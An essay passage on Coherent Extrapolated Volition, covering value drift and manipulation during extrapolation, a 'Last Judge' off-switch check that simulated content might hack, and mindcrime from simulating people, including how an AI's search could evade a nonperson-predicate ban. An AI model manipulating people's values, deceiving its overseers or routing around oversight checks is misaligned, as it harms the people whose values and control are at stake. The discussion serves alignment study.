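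If the AI relies on people's actual attitudes about how to reflect, it will find that many are as divided about this as they are about other things. It is also unclear why a wish about your desires should overrule the desires themselves. Finally, this approach cannot correct people's present preferences about reflection, which may be mistaken. For example, someone might happily agree to look at a pattern of pixels that reprograms anyone who sees it. Someone else might find that their favorite method of reflection would lead them to give up a value they cherish, and reasonably count this against the method.

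An idealized self could choose the extrapolation procedure, but the AI needs a procedure to find that self. The AI could look for a procedure that the resulting self endorses, but bad procedures can meet this condition too easily. A person whom an AI has brainwashed into valuing paperclips will probably approve of the brainwashing, because it led to more paperclips. More checking doesn't obviously help. Ten copies of Joe could think about each step for a thousand years, but then Joe might ask why not use a hundred, and who should check their work.

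Carlsmith concludes that people must partly choose what to value, and that no hypothetical self can make that choice entirely for them. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self, even if every procedure led to it. Hypothetical selves can still be useful advisers. Although Joe's hypothetical selves differ in other ways, hardly any of them would want him to spend his life eating bricks, and he can learn something from that agreement.

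Yudkowsky's view is similar in some ways. He doubted that any grand theory would settle morality, and wrote that people would have to find the answer "by making the decision". He also expected direct voting to replace CEV once people were wise enough for their votes to match their volitions. Until then, the AI has to predict their choices. If Carlsmith is right, in some cases there may be no definite answer to predict until people choose.

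### Yudkowsky's safeguards

*The Meaning of Right* considers a crude form of manipulation, a pill that would make Yudkowsky want to kill people. Killing would still not be right, because the pill would change what he did but not the fixed computation that he means by "right". That computation includes the arguments that would sway him and also determines what counts as an argument. The AI would therefore have to decide whether the egoist novel is an argument or works like the pill, and Yudkowsky's account permits either answer.

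The case of Fred and Steve suggests how to decide. The AI discounts Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred would repudiate it, whatever the programmers think of hatred. Fred's wish to stop hating is also robust. It begins as a hope to become a "celestial being of pure energy" who hates nobody, and it grows even after he learns that such beings are a myth. But the same test would remove compassion from another Fred who despised it, hoped to lose it, and later felt ashamed of having spared his enemies. Yudkowsky thinks most people wish to be kinder, but admits he is relying on intuition and calls this "worthless reasoning".

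He also gave distant selves more power to warn than to command, as in the cheesecake example. Under that rule, galaxy Joe could not make Joe build the mirrors, but he might still stop Joe from creating the puppies, because his advice about them was a warning. A future self who had drifted into egoism might veto a charity in the same way. Yudkowsky soon moved the rule out of the initial dynamic, so it might not apply when the AI chooses its successor, which is when a drifted self could do the most damage.

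### The search for a definition of manipulation

More recently, Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, looks for a definition of manipulation that could guide a brain-like AI and finds none he can use. He thinks the everyday concept depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, people trace the action back to Bob's will instead of yours, as if neither will had causes of its own. An AI that understood you very well would find causes for everything you want, so it might see little difference between advising you and manipulating you. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Asking them afterwards doesn't help, because a brainwashed person is glad of the brainwashing.

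Byrnes considers a definition close to CEV, in which an AI manipulates you if it pushes you away from what you would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, and advises you if it pushes you towards that conclusion. He considers this a possibility, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether the person would go mad. CEV also has to keep manipulation out of the reflection itself, but this definition can identify manipulation only after the reflection has produced its result.

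Another option is to let an AI inform people as long as it doesn't try to influence what they end up wanting. Byrnes thinks this matches common sense well, but he rejects it because an AI that explains something difficult must try to make people understand it, and what they believe affects what they want. The idea may be more useful inside an extrapolation, where a ban on choosing arguments for their effect on the final values would stop the AI from deliberately steering the result. The ban would not exclude the novel, which could change Joe's values without anyone having chosen it for that purpose.

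A commenter on the post is more hopeful. They expect a precise concept of non-manipulation to exist, because any mind that divides a problem among its parts must stop those parts from overwriting one another's goals. But the commenter admits that this argument does not show what the concept is.

### Letting someone check the result

If the AI cannot reliably detect value drift, a human could look at the outcome before the AI acts. Arbital illustrates the dilemma this creates with the example of ancient Greeks building CEV. If they looked at the outcome, they might be horrified that it contained no glorious deaths in combat and reject it. If they refused on principle to look, a design error might turn their world into paperclips.

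Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 seeing America in 2000. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and some might wonder whether abolition had been a mistake. He expects any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. A human check could therefore block the moral progress that CEV is supposed to allow.

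Yudkowsky's compromise is a Last Judge who can reject the outcome, and he wants someone tolerant and broad-minded for the role. He would let the programmers stop the AI but not adjust its results: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that the programmers learn only that the outcome was rejected and can't use the rejection to steer the next attempt.

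The judge would still have a hard job. Yudkowsky imagines a judge who sees grieving parents, reads wise-sounding justifications for what happened to their infants, and must decide whether to shut the AI down. He doubts that he could answer ten such questions without getting any wrong. Arbital also warns that the simulated future could contain material capable of hacking a mind, so a judge who looked inside the process might approve the outcome because the material had manipulated them too.

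Arbital proposes guarding against a selfish majority by having the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors vote yes or no on the result of extrapolating all humanity. If it voted no, the AI would extrapolate everyone again, leaving out the parts of them that would disregard other people if they had unchecked power. The contributors' volition would then vote on the new result, and a second no would shut the AI down. Extrapolated contributors might be harder to shock, because they might see past the prejudices of their own time. But if something like the egoist novel had persuaded everyone during the extrapolation, it would probably have persuaded the contributors too. A judge who had not been extrapolated might notice the change, but could also mistake real moral progress for drift.

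## Whether the process would create and harm simulated people

The AI has to work out the outcome before a judge can review it, and that work may itself harm people. It has to predict what someone would think after gaining new knowledge and growing up for another fifty years. In 2004, Yudkowsky had in mind "a detailed model of each individual mind", with as much detail as the prediction needed. A sufficiently detailed model of a person may also be a person. If so, the AI might create, alter and delete a great many people to find out what the original people want.

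### From a detailed model to a person

Arbital's *Mindcrime* introduces the problem with the example of modeling an airplane. A rough model needs little more than the plane's shape, mass and engine power. A model accurate enough for engineers must also follow the air over the wings and the forces on the fan blades, and the more accurate its predictions become, the more its calculations resemble a detailed simulation of the flight. The same could happen when the AI models Fred. A simple model can predict that he will ask for whichever box he thinks holds the diamond. But to predict what he would think of moral philosophy after decades of study, the AI may need calculations that closely resemble his own thinking.

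An accurate model must also predict what people say about themselves. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky imagines asking a detailed model of himself who it is and whether it is conscious. It answers that it is Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seems to have experiences, for much the same reason he would. A program could give that answer without being conscious, but if it reaches the answer by the same steps he does, it is hard to say what it lacks.

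Harm to a model counts even if the model is not the same person as its subject. Whether galaxy Joe is still Joe may affect his authority over Joe, but not whether he can suffer. A model that gets Fred's childhood wrong is a poor copy of Fred, but it may still be a person.

Bostrom calls moral harm inside a computation *mindcrime*. In chapter 8 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology. It puts them in simulated surroundings, exposes them to various stimuli, and destroys them when they are no longer useful, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. He thinks this could be morally equivalent to genocide, with far more victims than any in history. People overlook the danger because they usually care about what happens inside a computer only if it affects the world outside. He does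 not claim that creating conscious simulations is always wrong, since much would depend on how they lived, and especially on how their lives felt to them.

The number of victims could far exceed the number of living people, because an AI may consider many possibilities for each person. For example, it might follow everyone alive along 1,000 different paths to see how much the order of arguments matters.

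Illustrative calculation: 8 billion people × 1,000 paths = 8 trillion runs.

If each run covers fifty years, the total is 400 trillion years of experience. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that a program produces the same amount of experience when it runs in half the time, and that two runs produce twice as much as one. If so, faster computers would not reduce the total, and an AI that measured path dependence by brute force would increase the possible harm with every path it checked. The parliamentary model has the same difficulty, since it needs many versions of each person. The AI might also have to drive some simulated people insane before it could tell which versions to exclude from the parliament.

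### Predicting people without running them

Yudkowsky considered this problem in 2004 and pointed out that he can imagine other people, at least approximately, without creating new people in his head. A ban on conscious simulations might limit how well the AI can predict an individual, and the AI probably cannot foresee that someone will walk into a particular barbershop in five years. But he thought a population can be easier to predict, as in his example of 99 per cent confidence that 78 to 82 per cent of people would agree. Many personal details may not matter, because they only add to the spread or do not affect what people agree about.

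By ordinary polling statistics, a random sample of about 2,650 people would give that degree of confidence about an 80 per cent share if the AI could extrapolate individuals perfectly. Following each of them along 1,000 paths would take 2.65 million runs instead of 8 trillion, but that could still mean millions of deaths. The AI also could not extrapolate the sample one person at a time. CEV depends on how people would influence each other as they grew up together, so each simulated person would need a simulated society.

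Yudkowsky had reservations about his own reply, because a ban on conscious simulations might bias the results or prevent the extrapolation from starting. For example, if the permitted models captured people's habits well but their deeper reflection badly, the AI would underestimate how far their values would change. The ban might also prevent the AI from addressing particular moral questions, including what counts as a conscious simulation. He asked his readers to raise the matter again in a year.

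A more technical version of the reply, which Yudkowsky discusses in a later article on mindcrime, is that an efficient model might not contain any whole person. If the AI doesn't know whether Fred trusts his brother, it can record a 70 per cent chance that he does and use that number in the calculation, rather than simulate one Fred who does and another who doesn't. The earlier example of arguments A and B was even simpler because it represented a person's values by a single number, and deleting a number raises no moral concern.

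But the example specified how each argument would change the number. A real AI would have to discover how an argument affects someone, which may require reproducing much of that person's reasoning. Yudkowsky adds that labelling an element of a model "abstract" doesn't remove it from the computation, and the whole system may still be conscious. Creating a mind probably doesn't require simulating every neuron. The AI could treat some parts of Fred as probabilities and still compute the rest in enough detail to make a person. Efficient modelling may greatly reduce the number of simulated people, but nobody yet knows enough about how such models would work to say that the number would be zero.

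### A test for programs that are not people

It would help if the AI could check each model with a *nonperson predicate* before running it. This test identifies some programs as definitely not persons and returns "don't know" for the rest. It may return "don't know" for any number of programs that are not persons, but it must never identify a person as a nonperson. Designers could combine several such tests, and a program would be safe to run if any one of them identified it as a nonperson.

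A test that always returns "don't know" meets this definition, but an AI that relied on it could not run anything. A useful test must be able to confirm that some models of people are not themselves people, and those models must be good enough for the AI's work. In principle, designers could build such a test without a full theory of consciousness, because they need to know only what guarantees its absence, not everything that produces it. Yudkowsky suspected that in practice nobody could resolve their confusion about one part of the problem without resolving the rest. In 2008 he had no nontrivial test to offer.

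Designers cannot safely approve a broad category of programs by subject, even one as seemingly harmless as simulations of gravity. Arbital points out that an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in theory act as a computer and run a person. The same is true of any class of programs that can carry out every possible computation.

This becomes a practical problem when an AI searches for accurate models. Suppose that the AI may not use an obvious simulation of Fred, so it searches the permitted programs for the one that predicts him best. If the best way to predict Fred is to think like him, that program may be a disguised equivalent of the banned simulation, perhaps one that the designers would classify as a model of gravity. This can happen without the AI intending to evade the rule, because selecting for accuracy tends to find exactly those programs that the test has cleared by mistake.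 Yudkowsky calls this pattern the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem.

A commenter on the 2008 essay suggested forbidding the AI from running certain models while letting it reason about their general properties. Mathematicians often prove things about a program without running it. But the AI's reasoning is also a computation, so it would have to pass the same test.

### Asking the AI what a person is

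Another commenter asked why the designers must solve this problem when they are building an AI to answer hard moral questions. The reply was that the AI would have to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious. To work out what people would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought, it might create people to do that thinking. Yudkowsky calls this a *development-order* problem, because the AI needs to know what counts as a person before it can safely investigate the question.

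CEV is especially exposed to this problem because it settles moral questions by predicting how people would settle them. Bostrom's partial answer is that the AI can begin with a rough estimate of what humanity would want and let that estimate guide its research. If it expects people to condemn simulations full of suffering, it has a reason not to run them while it refines the estimate. This works for agony, which the AI can expect people to condemn without simulating anyone. It helps much less with a half-abstract model that may or may not be a person, because the AI can't so easily estimate what people would conclude about it.

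### Proposed ways out

One of several lines of research Yudkowsky lists is to build an AI that does not model minds, or that uses only a narrow class of models its designers are confident are not conscious. Such an AI would also be less able to manipulate its programmers. But it could not carry out CEV, which consists largely of modelling minds. Even ordinary tasks can involve some modelling of minds. For example, it is easier to follow the instructions on a toaster oven after working out what their author meant. The restriction therefore suits an earlier AI with a limited task better than it suits CEV.

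The AI could instead store every simulated person and keep them happy, or at least free from suffering, while it helps humans understand consciousness. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar proposal for early AI systems, whose makers could preserve copies and compensate them later. They also compare the survival of an emulated human to waking from a coma, which suggests that saving and stopping a simulation is not like killing someone. But storing people would not prevent them from suffering during the simulation, and a rule against suffering could distort the result, since people learn some of what they value through grief and failure. The simulated people also could not give informed consent. An accurate model of Fred believes that he is Fred, and if the AI told him the truth, he would no longer show what the real Fred would think. Afterwards, humanity might have an obligation to provide a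 future for a thousand stored people for every living person.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, would accept the harm if it were temporary. They imagine an AI that commits mindcrime only until it is mature enough to see that its own values forbid it. They count this as a qualified success, because the benefits of a good future would far outweigh the harm, and a delay to fix the fault might let a worse AI arrive first. The argument depends on the harm ending, but if the AI's values permit mindcrime, the harm may continue for as long as the AI exists.

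Temporary simulations could also do a lot of harm, since a fast AI could run trillions of lives before it finished. Yudkowsky allows that the future might outweigh a few trillion deaths, but thinks that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too. Another participant in the reading group supposes that there are 63 billion simulated people and 7 billion others. If nobody can tell whether they are simulated, each should be 90 per cent confident that they are, and anyone who dismisses the interests of simulated people is probably dismissing their own. This is a reason to count the harm, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighs everything else.

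The remaining option is to settle the philosophy first, in enough detail to state the answer to an AI and without gaps that its search could exploit. Yudkowsky suggests attempting this within a couple of decades. It would remove the development-order problem, but humans would have to do unaided one of the things they wanted help with, and philosophers still disagree about the basic issue.

### Whether simulated people would be conscious

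*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that simulated people would not be conscious. Even a perfect simulation of a rainstorm makes nothing wet. On this view, a simulated brain likewise reproduces the structure of a brain's activity without any feeling, so an AI could run 8 trillion extrapolations and harm nobody. The analogy assumes that consciousness is like wetness, but it could instead be like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform.

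Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that calling a system a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. They argue that if consciousness depends on how a system's internal states cause one another, then any machine that physically has the same organization has the same conscious properties. They do not claim that all simulations have that organization. A lookup table, for example, could behave exactly like a person by storing the right response to every possible series of inputs, yet lack the person's internal mechanism.

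This gives some hope to the designers of CEV, who need only Fred's answers. A model that reached the same answers by a very different route might not be conscious. But the AI might have to simulate Fred to fill in the lookup table. Kanai and Ma's argument also can't serve as a nonperson predicate, because it only shows, on their assumption, when a simulation would share a person's consciousness. A system organized differently might be conscious in its own way.

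In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. Respondents thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of it. The survey probably over-represents people who already took the possibility seriously, so it is weak evidence about expert opinion generally. Even so, a designer of CEV would need to be very confident that simulated people feel nothing before running trillions of them.

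Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. If simulated people are conscious, a Fred who existed only as a step in a calculation would then matter as much as the Fred who asked for box A. Bostrom and Shulman add that regulators may need to monitor harm that occurs entirely within an AI's private thought.

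CEV itself might not protect simulated people, because it starts from the wishes of humans who are already alive. Bostrom worries that if the AI acts only on broad agreement, a minority could block protection for digital minds. Yudkowsky imagines a selfish majority that lets anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating and torturing innocent conscious beings. The majority would lose nothing under this rule. A Last Judge could reject that future, but could not undo any harm to people the AI had simulated to predict it.
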